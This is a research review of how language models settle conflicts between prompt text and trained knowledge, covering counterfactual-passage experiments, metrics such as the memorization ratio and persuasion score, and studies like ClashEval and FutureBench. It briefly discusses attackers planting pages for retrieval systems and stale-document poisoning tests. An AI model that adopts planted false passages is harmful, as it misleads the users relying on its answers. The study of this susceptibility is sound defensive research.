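# Prompt or memory: which source language models answer from, and how far they defer to the dates they are given

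## Two sources for an answer, and three kinds of date in a prompt

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People ask factual questions of chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on these models. The information in an answer can come from two sources. One is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The other is the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it starts to answer. The prompt contains the question and often documents, instructions, earlier messages and a line giving the date.

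Usually the two sources agree, or only one of them contains an answer. They conflict when the prompt supports one answer and the model's weights another. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) illustrates this with the baseball player Juan Soto. In its figure, a user asks which team Soto plays for, and the model's training data stop at the end of 2024. The model's weights favour the San Diego Padres, but the prompt contains a passage in which Soto joins the New York Mets in 2025. (The figure simplifies Soto's career. He played a season for the New York Yankees in between and signed with the Mets in December 2024.) The example raises the separate questions of which team the model should name and which it will name.

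### How facts get into the weights

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, which documents a family of downloadable models, gives the collection's size as "trillions of tokens". The model learns facts because training adjusts its weights to make the text it has just processed slightly more probable. If many documents place Soto's name near the Padres, "Padres" becomes a likely continuation of a sentence about Soto's team. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) accordingly writes factual question answering as *p*(answer | question), the probability of an answer given the words of the question.

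Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, traced the process by adding passages about invented subjects, including a fortieth government of Mars, to the training data of a partly trained model. By their account, each encounter with a fact raises its probability a little, and part of that gain fades as training moves on to other text. The gains accumulate when a fact appears often enough to outpace this loss, so one that appears only once or twice may leave little trace.

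Post-training is the later stage in which developers use example conversations and scored answers to adjust the pre-trained model so that it follows instructions and behaves as an assistant. It can add facts, but it matters here mainly because it shapes what the model does with a document or date it is given.

*Parametric memory* is the usual name for what a model can state from its trained weights, or parameters, without help from the prompt. Researchers measure it by asking a question with no supporting text, and the reply is called the *closed-book answer*. "Memory" is a loose word for this, since the weights contain no entry for Soto that anyone could look up. The answer may change when the question is reworded, a problem that *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls intra-memory conflict. One closed-book answer is therefore only a sample of what the weights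 would support. Some researchers ask each question in several paraphrases to see how firmly the model holds to its answer. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) uses a single reply per question so that the test is easy to repeat on every new model.

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so its knowledge becomes outdated. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. For the gpt-oss models it is June 2024. The cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives two dates for each model in its *Models overview*. The "training data cutoff" is the date the data end, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, these are January 2026 and August 2025. The account by Chang and colleagues suggests a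 reason for the gap. People keep writing about an event for years, so training data that end a few weeks after it include only the first reports.

### What the prompt adds

In this field, *context* means text supplied in the prompt. Each prediction depends on all the text before it, so putting a passage ahead of the question changes the relevant quantity from *p*(answer | question) to *p*(answer | passage, question). The Mets passage makes "Mets" more probable, but the weights don't change, so whatever made "Padres" probable is still there. Which source the model answers from depends on what it learned in training to do with this sort of text.

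Context can come from the user, who may paste in an article or just assert that Soto has moved. *Retrieval-augmented generation* fetches documents from the web or a private collection and places them in the prompt before the model answers. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions and facts that the developer or provider places before the user's message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, every conversation in Claude's apps starts with one, which supplies current information, such as details about the company's products. The version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a notice that access to two other Claude models was suspended in June 2026. Opus 5's training data end before that month, so the notice is its only source of information about the suspension.

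Developers could also update the weights, but full retraining is very expensive. Cheaper methods exist, but Xu and colleagues point out that continued training on new text can erase older knowledge, and that editing single facts can leave the weights internally inconsistent. Retrieval avoids these problems by leaving the weights unchanged, which also makes disagreement between the weights and the prompt unavoidable.

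### Why the two come to disagree

A *context-memory conflict* occurs when the context supports one answer and the model's parametric memory supports another. If the model's closed-book answer is "I don't know", there is no conflict, because the context supplies a missing answer instead of contradicting one.

Sometimes the document is false. The web contains honest mistakes and deliberate forgeries, users misremember things, and an attacker can plant a page hoping that a retrieval system will pick it up. Researchers also use *counterfactual contexts*, which are passages they write or edit to support a false answer. The passage about Soto would be one if it named the Chicago White Sox.

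The error can also be in the model's weights. Training text comes largely from the internet, and a model can learn its mistakes as easily as its correct claims. A document that contradicts the model may then be correcting something that was never true.

The Soto case is different again, because the model's memory was correct when the model acquired it and the world then changed. Xu and colleagues call this temporal misalignment. It affects *mutable facts*, which are facts of a kind that changes over time, such as an athlete's team or the holder of a political office. Wallat and colleagues built a test set that combines facts that changed during 2025 with stable ones such as birthplaces. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, divides facts slightly differently, into static, temporal and disputable facts. Disputable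 facts, where the answer depends on the point of view, are hard to use in tests because a document can contradict the model without either being wrong.

The document can also be the outdated source. A retrieval system may well fetch a page older than the model's training data, so that the weights hold the newer answer. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tests this case. Each test item pairs a timely answer, which is correct at the time of the test, with a superseded answer, which used to be correct and is supported by an outdated document.

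All these conflicts look the same within a single prompt, because in each one the passage gives one name and the closed-book answer is another. Telling them apart requires more information, and the obvious candidate is a date.

### Today's date, the document's date and the year in the question

"The date in the prompt" can mean at least three things, and studies of how models handle time often run them together.

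The *stated current date* is a line in the prompt that gives the current day or year. A model has no clock, so someone has to supply the date. OpenAI publishes a template for the system message of its gpt-oss models with one line for the knowledge cutoff and another for the current date, and the prompt for Claude Opus 5 has a slot where the product fills in the date. The model can use this line to work out how far the present is past its cutoff, and so how much may have changed, but not what has changed. Anthropic says the model should use the date to answer as a highly informed person in May 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date.

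The *document date* is a date attached to a passage to show when it was written. It may be only a header, such as "Retrieved documentation from" followed by a year, the wording used in one condition of *Stale-Document Poisoning*. It shows how old the information is and determines what words such as "today" mean in the text. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on questions that involve time, gives the example of a document about President Obama's climate policy published on 4 August 2015. "Today" in that document means 4 August 2015, no matter when someone reads it. The document date is easy to confuse with the dates of events that the document describes. In the Soto passage, "In 2025" is the date of the transfer, and someone could write the same sentence in 2030.

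The *question year* is a year named in the question, as in "who was prime minister in 1992?" Some questions only imply a year, as in Piryani and colleagues' example "Who was Prime Minister of the UK when the Berlin Wall fell?", where the model must first work out that the year is 1989. Search systems built for news archives try to match the question year to the document date when they rank documents, as *Evaluating Answer Reranking Strategies in Time-sensitive Question Answering* (2025) explains, but the two can differ. A history book from 2015 may be the best available source on 1992.

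Here, a model defers to a date when it gives the answer that the date calls for. What this involves differs for each kind of date. The table shows how, using the model with data to the end of 2024 and prompts with different contents.

| Kind of date | What the prompt contains | An answer that defers to it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated current date | "Today is 1 June 2026", and no article | The Padres as of late 2024, with a warning that well over a year has passed and players change teams |
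| Document date | An article dated May 2025 that names the Mets | The Mets, because the article is newer than the training data; an article dated 2021 would count for less than memory |
| Question year | "Which team did Soto play for in 2023?", with the Mets article attached | The Padres, whatever the article contains and whatever today's date is |

A single prompt can hold all three, and a model might respond well to one and ignore another. An experiment that changes the year in a document's header therefore gives no direct evidence about how the model treats a line stating today's date. The stated current date can also contradict what the model learned in training. If the prompt gives today's date as 1 June 2020, a model trained on data up to 2024 has reason to treat the line as a mistake, because it has learned about four years of later events. But the line may instead be a request to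 answer as people would have answered in 2020, and the model cannot tell which from the line alone.

### When the prompt should win

The Soto example shows that neither the prompt nor the model's memory always deserves priority. The Mets passage should override the old memory because team membership can change and the passage concerns a time that the training data do not cover. Both reasons apply equally to a false passage that names the White Sox, and as Wallat and colleagues note, a model cannot reject it on the ground that such facts are stable. It would need some other cue, such as a second document or the reputation of the source. For a birthplace, memory should take priority. Soto was born in Santo Domingo, and no later event could change that, so a model should reject a passage that gives Havana.

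Xu and colleagues conclude that models should not blindly follow either source. They think proposed remedies disagree partly because researchers have not separated the causes of conflict between the two. A method that pushes the model towards the context helps when the world has changed but does harm when the document is a forgery. Some of the researchers they survey would have the model report both answers and let the user choose. This suits the Soto question, where a reader can easily check, better than an automated system that has to act on one answer.

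What counts as correct also depends on the task. If a teacher hands out a story in which Soto plays for the White Sox and asks which team he plays for in the story, the answer is the White Sox, whichever team he plays for in reality. Reading comprehension, summarising and translation all work like this. Sun, Bai and Dredze, in *Task Matters*, observe that earlier analyses concentrated on question answering over a supplied passage, a setting that assumes the model should always rely on the passage. Tests differ on this point, so the same reply could pass one and fail another. Lai and Huang contrast their own test, which always treats the real-world answer as correct, with a task in the benchmark FaithEval that rewards a model for following a passage even where the passage contradicts the facts.

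Clear instructions can settle some of this in advance. Lai and Huang distinguish asking a model to check whether a passage is reliable from asking it to give the passage priority over its own knowledge. Prompts often combine the two requests, as in "verify the document, then answer from it." Without such instructions, when context should override memory is still an open question, and Augenstein names it as a gap in the research.

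Most experiments on conflict report a *context-following rate*, the share of conflict cases in which the model gives the answer the context supports. Whether a high rate is good depends on the passages and the task. A rate of 90 per cent is good if the passages are accurate reports of recent events and bad if they are forgeries. In a reading-comprehension test, it means the model got one question in ten wrong.

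## Experiments that plant a different answer in the context

To find out whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory, researchers can make the two disagree. They record the model's closed-book answer to a question, then write or edit a passage that supports a different answer. They ask the question again with the passage in the prompt and check which source the new reply matches. Suppose a model's closed-book answer for Juan Soto's team is the Padres, and the planted passage says he plays for the Chicago White Sox. The model would be very unlikely to answer "White Sox" without the passage, so that reply shows that it followed the passage, while "Padres" shows that it answered from memory. Some replies match neither, and most studies count these separately.

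### Why the closed-book answer comes first

The closed-book step separates real conflicts from cases where the passage merely fills a gap in the model's knowledge. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, each with a planted answer in the passage, and knows the true answer to 60. It adopts the planted answer on all 40 questions where it has no answer of its own, and on 35 of the 60 it knows. A researcher who skips the closed-book step would report a context-following rate of 75%, but the rate under real conflict is 35 out of 60, or 58%.

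The raw rate also makes models hard to compare. A model that knew only 20 of the answers, and also switched to the planted answer on 58% of those, would have a raw rate of about 92%. It would look far more compliant even though it handled conflicts in the same way.

Lai and Huang's FutureBench results show the effect in real models. The questions used for the table concern events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the knowledge cutoffs of all five models. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote a passage supporting a false answer. The prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and told the models to give the answer they believed.

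| Model | Questions it knew | Adopted the planted answer when it knew | Adopted it when it did not know | Adopted it overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 63% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 70% | 93% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 74% | 94% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 33% | 76% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 62% | 22% | 54% | 34% |

GPT-5.1 adopted 43% of the planted answers overall, but only 33% on questions it had answered correctly closed-book. It also answered nearly twice as many questions correctly closed-book as DeepSeek-V3, which accounts for part of the gap between their overall rates. The "did not know" group is broader here than in the worked example because it includes wrong closed-book answers as well as refusals. A passage can conflict with those wrong answers too.

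Small models can fail to answer from memory simply because they don't know the answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models, including GPT-2 and the smaller members of Pythia, a family of open research models. When the prompt gave no author, GPT-2 and the small Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test. They also almost never answered from memory when a sentence in the prompt named a false author.

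### Three ways to score the replies

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used the memorization ratio, which, unlike the context-following rate, leaves out replies that match neither source:

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here M is the memorization ratio, pₒ is the share of replies that give the original answer, and pₛ is the share that give the substitute answer planted in the passage. M is 0 if the model always answers from the passage and 1 if it always answers from memory.

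The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave models documents with false answers to questions that the models had answered correctly without help. GPT-4o followed the document in 60.8% of cases and a small Llama 3 model in 52.9%, so GPT-4o looks more compliant. But GPT-4o also kept its own answer more often, in 32.7% of cases against 20.8%. Its memorization ratio is therefore about 35%, against 28% for Llama 3, which makes Llama 3 look more compliant. The rankings differ because the ratio ignores replies that matched neither source, which made up 26% of Llama 3's replies.

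Both scores count final answers, so they miss a passage that makes a model less sure without changing its reply. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure instead how far a passage shifts the probabilities of all possible answers. Their *persuasion score* applies to one passage and one question:

ψ(c, q(e)) = Σ p(a | c, q(e)) × ln [ p(a | c, q(e)) / p(a | q(e)) ], summed over all answers a

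Here ψ is the persuasion score, c is the context, and a is a possible answer. Filling the template q, such as "Which team does … play for?", with an entity e, such as Soto, gives the question q(e). The term p(a | c, q(e)) is the probability of the answer after the context and the question, while p(a | q(e)) is its probability averaged over all the contexts that might have come before the question. The natural logarithm, ln, gives the score in units called nats. The score is zero when the context leaves the probabilities at their average, and it grows as the context moves them away.

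The *susceptibility score* belongs to the question about an entity, whatever the passage:

χ(q(e)) = Σ p(c) × ψ(c, q(e)), summed over all contexts c

The susceptibility score χ is the average persuasion score over all contexts, with each context c weighted by its probability p(c). When χ is high, context easily moves the model's answer about that entity.

Suppose that only two passages about Soto exist and that they are equally likely. After the passage that names the Mets, the model gives "Mets" a probability of 0.9 and "Padres" 0.1. After the one that names the Padres, the probabilities are reversed. The average is 0.5 for each team, so each passage has a persuasion score of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The susceptibility score is the average of the two persuasion scores, so it is also 0.37. It would reach its maximum for two equally likely answers, ln 2 or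 about 0.69, if the model always named the team in the passage, and it would be zero if the passages made no difference. Both scores measure how far the probabilities move but not in which direction, so the Padres passage has the same persuasion score as the Mets passage even though it agrees with the model's memory.

Because summing over every possible text is impossible, Du and colleagues sampled 600 contexts for each of 122 kinds of fact and used only next-token probabilities. The scores therefore depend on the sample and don't distinguish between answers that begin with the same token. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, susceptibility scores on open-ended questions were significantly lower for familiar entities than for invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact. High memorization ratios went with only low susceptibility, but low ratios went with anything from low to high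 susceptibility, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

### From swapped names to fluent passages

Longpre and colleagues took questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers and replaced every mention of the answer in the supporting passage, usually with another item of the same type. In one example, they altered a passage to read that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered that the country fought Germany. They mainly tested versions of T5, an early Google language model, that were further trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. A version trained on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, still gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases. A version trained on questions about news articles did so in up to 75%. Many other replies matched neither answer, so the Natural Questions version rarely gave the planted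 answer more than half the time.

Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly from the unaltered passage, but did not check whether it could also answer them closed-book, without the passage. Their filter therefore shows that the model could read the answer in the passage, but not that it remembered it. If the model gave the original answer after the swap, that answer must have come from its weights, but if it gave the planted one, it may have had no remembered answer that conflicted with the passage.

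Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that clumsy editing had made the passages easy to dismiss, because swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage consistent with the old answer. In their example, a sentence calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. So they had ChatGPT write passages from scratch to support the planted answers. One presents Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a royal palace and an official government website.

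Xie and colleagues also filtered more strictly. They had each model give a closed-book answer and write out the background it recalled. They dropped a question if the model had no answer, or if a checking program found that either the recalled background or the planted passage did not support the answer it was meant to support. They also dropped it if the model changed its answer after reading its own recalled background, since this suggested that the answer was unstable. For ChatGPT, just under 8,000 of about 14,300 questions remained in PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

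ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 tended to give their remembered answers when the context contained swapped names, but usually gave the planted answers when it contained the generated passages. With two such passages in the prompt and none supporting the remembered answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2. With one passage supporting each answer, the ratio rose to 43% for ChatGPT and 65% for GPT-4.

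### Graded errors and real documents

Wu and colleagues planted answers that ranged from nearly right to absurd. They wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, from drug doses to Olympic records, and made several altered copies of the document that answered each question. They multiplied numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10 and moved years by up to a century. For names, they asked for slight, significant and comical changes. For example, "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface".

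The models followed the document less often as the error in it grew. One question was when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee of the US House of Representatives. The true answer is 1976, and GPT-4o's closed-book answer was 1975. When the document gave 1965, GPT-4o answered 1965. When it gave 1899 or 2053, GPT-4o went back to 1975. A false year can override memory if it is close enough to be believable.

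Models also differed in how often they followed a false document. When only the closed-book answer was right, Claude Opus followed the document in 31.3% of cases, about half GPT-4o's 60.8%. Both models followed the document about 90% of the time when only the document was right, so Claude Opus did not disregard documents in general. Models preferred the document less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answer. For every ten-point rise in that answer's probability, the rate fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

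Researchers inserted all the errors in ClashEval's documents. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) did the reverse in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, testing whether correct documents could replace wrong memories. They collected closed-book answers and discarded the correct ones. They then used a language-inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, to discard any answer that the document did not contradict. Finally, they asked the remaining questions again with the documents attached. In one case, the model answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but according to a genuine passage about his life, it was cholera.

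Across six question sets, three open models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B) kept the old answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. But Llama 2 and Mixtral gave the right answer only about 77% of the time on average, and switched to a different wrong answer in about a fifth of cases.

Models more often kept the answer they had given without the document when that answer also appeared somewhere in it. For example, one passage says that Coldplay headlined a Super Bowl halftime show with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. A model that had first answered Beyoncé might still name her as the main performer after reading it. Kortukov and colleagues call this *parametric bias* and tested it by adding the label "Unrelated text" and the model's wrong answer after the document. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 then kept its wrong answer in 12.5% of cases, up from 1.4%.

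### Newer models

All these experiments used models that developers replaced long ago. The FutureBench table gives the most direct update. On questions they could answer, GPT-4.1 mini adopted 74% of fluent false answers and o4-mini 22%. Both are OpenAI models from April 2025, so the results don't support a single conclusion about modern models. Xie and colleagues' prompt told models to answer from the evidence, whereas Lai and Huang's told them to give the answer they believed, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

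Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the comparison between crude and fluent passages on a wider range of models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral 3. Their basic test puts a bare false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London," before the question. Replacing that statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same falsehood raised the probability of the planted answer in all 31 models. The increases ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

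Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, looked for the same conflict in a writing task instead of question answering. They gave nine open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, short lists of true or altered facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked them to write sentences stating those facts. Altered facts lowered the average score for faithfulness to the input by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some outputs still followed the model's memory instead of the input. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, despite an instruction to preserve every value exactly.

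### Why early models looked stubborn and later ones compliant

The results suggest that models became more likely to follow the prompt between 2021 and 2024. But the experiments also changed over that period, and the trend has at least three possible explanations.

Much of the tendency to repeat remembered answers that Longpre and colleagues found came from the extra training their models had received. On Natural Questions test items whose answers had also appeared in that training, one model had a memorization ratio of 27%, compared with 1.5% on items whose answers had not. The headline figures therefore reflect answers practised in that training more than facts learned in pre-training. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) also swapped names, but its main model had learned to answer from many retrieved passages at once. That model gave the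 remembered answer in less than 3.6% of cases on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Well before ChatGPT, then, name-swap experiments had found a model that usually didn't fall back on its remembered answer.

However, the type of model cannot be the whole explanation, because Xie and colleagues got both results from the same models. Growth in size doesn't explain the results either, since on its own it should have made later models rely more on memory. Longpre and colleagues saw the memorization ratio on familiar questions rise from under 15% to at least 50% as their models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models tended to rely more on memory, although model families differed.

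*The fluency of the passage.* The comparison by Xie and colleagues is the strongest evidence for this explanation because it changes the passage and keeps the models fixed. However, the generated passages also gave reasons to believe the planted answer and lacked leftover clues to the old one, so fluency wasn't the only change. The planted answers also differed, since swaps used a random item of the same type, whereas the generated passages supported the true answer whenever the model's own was wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on 44% of PopQA, so some of what looks like gullibility was the model correcting its own wrong answers.

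Fouilhé and colleagues removed that last problem by keeping the false claim the same, and fluent passages still had more effect. They also tested whether extra text alone could produce the effect. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the rate at which the model gave the planted answer from 29% to 93%. In Qwen3 and Ministral models, the same kind of filler often lowered the rate. The content of the passage therefore seems to matter for recent models, but length alone could explain much of the effect in some older ones.

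*The plausibility of the planted answer.* Random swaps can produce very strange claims, such as the fashion designer Mary Quant guarding the gates of heaven. Longpre and colleagues also tried deliberately nonsensical swaps. When they replaced a number or date with a name, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions from the training set. ClashEval, which varied plausibility in finer steps, had similar results. However, models sometimes accept implausible answers. Xie and colleagues got high compliance with passages as odd as the one about Néma. They read 50 cases in which a model had not complied, and attributed 34 to ambiguous passages, common-sense questions or questions that strongly suggested their own answer.

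The real documents used by Kortukov and colleagues were the most plausible and fluent, and models almost never kept their old answer after reading them. But that experiment used only questions that the models had got wrong, and models are often less confident in wrong answers. ClashEval found that models yield more readily when they are less confident, so low confidence may explain part of the result. Confidence in the original answer is a fourth difference between the designs, and it is easy to overlook because every study describes its cases as conflicts.

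There is better evidence that fluency and plausibility affect whether a model follows the context than that models in general have changed over time, because researchers varied fluency and plausibility while testing the same models. The special training of the 2021 models explains much of the remaining difference between early and later results. Early models' apparent tendency to keep their memorized answers therefore mostly reflects how researchers trained and tested them.

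### What the design can miss

A program that looks for an exact match can misjudge which source a reply matches, because it counts "the Astros" as different from "the Houston Astros". Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the replies that their program had classed as matching neither answer after an ordinary name swap, and found that a fifth were versions of one answer or the other. After swaps between two names for the same thing, 40% of such replies were versions of the original answer. Strict matching therefore understates how often models answer from memory or from the context, and overstates how often they do neither. Kortukov and colleagues avoided this problem by using a program trained to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

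Looser matching has the opposite weakness, because a reply such as "the Mets, though he used to play for the Padres" contains both answers. Xie and colleagues dealt with this by making the test multiple choice, with the remembered answer, the planted answer and "uncertain" as options. That makes scoring easy, but it puts the remembered answer into the prompt, so a model can choose it even if it would not otherwise have produced it.

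Many recent studies use a second language model as the judge, and Kochelka and colleagues show how the judge's errors can create an apparent effect. When Kimi K3 was the judge, altering the facts lowered faithfulness scores by 0.05 points. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same texts, the drop was 0.18 points. DeepSeek's scores fell within one point of the human scores 81% of the time, but its errors were spread unevenly between true and altered inputs, so they looked like an effect of memory on the models that wrote the texts. On a separate sample not used to tune the judge's instructions, DeepSeek agreed with people much less than Kimi K3 did.

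Lai and Huang had GPT-5.1 check 200 labels from their main judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the passages. The two models agreed on 92% of the labels, and on 90% of those that Gemini had labelled as adopting the planted answer. Errors of that size could not produce the gap between 22% and 74%, but they could affect differences of a few points. No people checked the labels, so an error that both judges made would go unnoticed.

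A model that gives the planted answer may have treated the passage as better evidence than its memory, or it may have taken the question as a reading exercise. Even perfect scoring can't show which, and asking the model helps little. Lai and Huang retested 31 cases in which o4-mini had dropped a correct answer for a planted one. They asked it to state what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It adopted the false answer again in 27 cases, and its replies did not mention its earlier answer or point out a conflict.

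Results may also not carry over from one wording to another. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement the same and changed only the question, for example from "What is the capital of Poland?" to "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In one Qwen3 model, this changed the rate of answers from memory by 95 percentage points. A figure from a single template is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in general.

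The usual design also simplifies practice by supplying one passage, while a search often returns several that disagree. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, ran unambiguous questions through Google Search and found conflicting answers among the top ten results for about 25% of them. ClashEval's rates are not estimates of how often models go wrong in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues included far more errors in the test than a normal search would return. The passages in FutureBench do not give a source or the date they were written.

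## What shifts the balance between prompt and memory

A single planted answer shows whether a model used the prompt or its memory in one setting, but not why. To find out, some researchers keep the conflict between the two fixed and vary something around it, such as the task, the instructions, the claim's supposed source or how well known the fact is. Others vary the model's training.

### The task and the instructions

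Sun and colleagues built several tasks from the same conflicts. They asked each model yes-or-no questions in several wordings and kept the questions on which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then paired each question with passages that agreed with the remembered answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a passage that attributes them to Mars's gravity contradicts it plausibly, and one that attributes them to a dance party contradicts it implausibly. The plausible passages came from question sets in which real sources disagree.

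The model had to answer only from the passage in the passage task, and to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge in the memory task. The table shows how often five open models chose the correct option out of four, which was the passage's answer in the passage task and the remembered answer in the memory task.

| Model | Passage task: passage agrees | Passage task: plausible conflict | Passage task: implausible conflict | Memory task: passage agrees | Memory task: plausible conflict | Memory task: implausible conflict |
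|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 38.2% | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |
| OLMo2 7B | 56.8% | 48.9% | 55.1% | 55.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% |
| OLMo2 13B | 25.9% | 16.0% | 4.8% | 57.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.8% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 87.4% | 70.2% | 41.6% | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |

Models drew on both the passage and their memory, even when told to use only one of them. If they had used only the permitted source, their accuracy would have been about the same whichever passage they saw. But in the memory task, plausible conflicting passages cut accuracy by 26 to 51 points. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, fell further, from 89.2% to 33.7%, but scored 71.8% when the conflicting passage was implausible. In the passage task, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. Conflict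 made little difference when the task was just to copy out the sentence containing the answer.

Under another prompt, the models had to combine the passage with their own knowledge and list every correct option. When the passage was plausible but conflicted with the model's memory, each of the five open models listed exactly the two expected answers in at most 2.1% of cases. A system that relies on a model to report both sides of a conflict would probably need a more explicit instruction.

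Adding an explanation of why the new answer was right made the passage harder to ignore. With the explanation, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 25.7% to 4.1% in the memory task and rose from 70.2% to 85.5% in the passage task. Firmer instructions, such as "You MUST strictly and exclusively use", had much less effect. In the memory task with plausible conflicts, Mistral 7B scored between 15% and 23% whether the wording was weak, neutral or strong. Sun and colleagues conclude that the pattern of results holds at every strength of instruction, but Mistral's figures in this experiment support that only for the memory task. In the passage task, Mistral did better with plausible conflicting passages than with agreeing ones, the reverse of the main result.

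*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that some models follow an instruction to answer from memory far more closely than others. Each prompt paired one of 100 PopQA questions with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%, Llama 4 Maverick 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

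GPT-5.5's low rate contrasts with GPT-5.2's poor score in the memory task, but the tests differed as well as the model versions. Sun and colleagues used passages defending answers that some real sources support, and their instruction did not mention errors. Jeripity Venkata used a bare sentence with a randomly chosen name and warned the models about it. Both differences should make Jeripity Venkata's document easier to dismiss, but neither study tested them separately.

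Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, got results between these two. Telling six models to trust their own knowledge if it conflicted with the passage almost doubled the memorization ratio. Asking the models to first write out what they knew raised it further, but few models exceeded 60% on scientific or factual questions.

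Comparisons like these can mislead if an instruction also changes the form of the reply. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes two instructions that produced differently formatted answers, which were scored by a program more sensitive to one format than the other. The difference in scores was therefore not a reliable measure of how much the instruction had changed the model's reliance on the context. Multiple-choice tests reduce this risk, but Jeripity Venkata searched free-text replies for matching words.

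### Who makes the claim

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, found that a correct claim usually raised the odds of a correct answer more when it was attributed to a document than to the user. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic, attributing the same claims to either source. For GPT-4o on common-sense questions, a correct claim multiplied the estimated odds of a correct answer by 7.9 when attributed to the user and by 10.5 when attributed to the document, a ratio of 0.75. Across all 54 combinations of model and question set, the ratio averaged 0.90 and was below 1 in 39.

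Documents were also more persuasive than users when they were wrong. Models kept a correct answer about 41% of the time when the user made a false claim and 31% when a document did. But this difference depended on the stilted wording of the first set of claims, which used fixed templates. When GPT-4o instead wrote claims to suit each question, the average ratio rose from about 0.85 to 0.97 on common sense and 0.99 on arithmetic, so it hardly mattered which source a claim was attributed to. Models also calculate arithmetic answers more than they remember them, so these results may not apply to facts such as an athlete's team.

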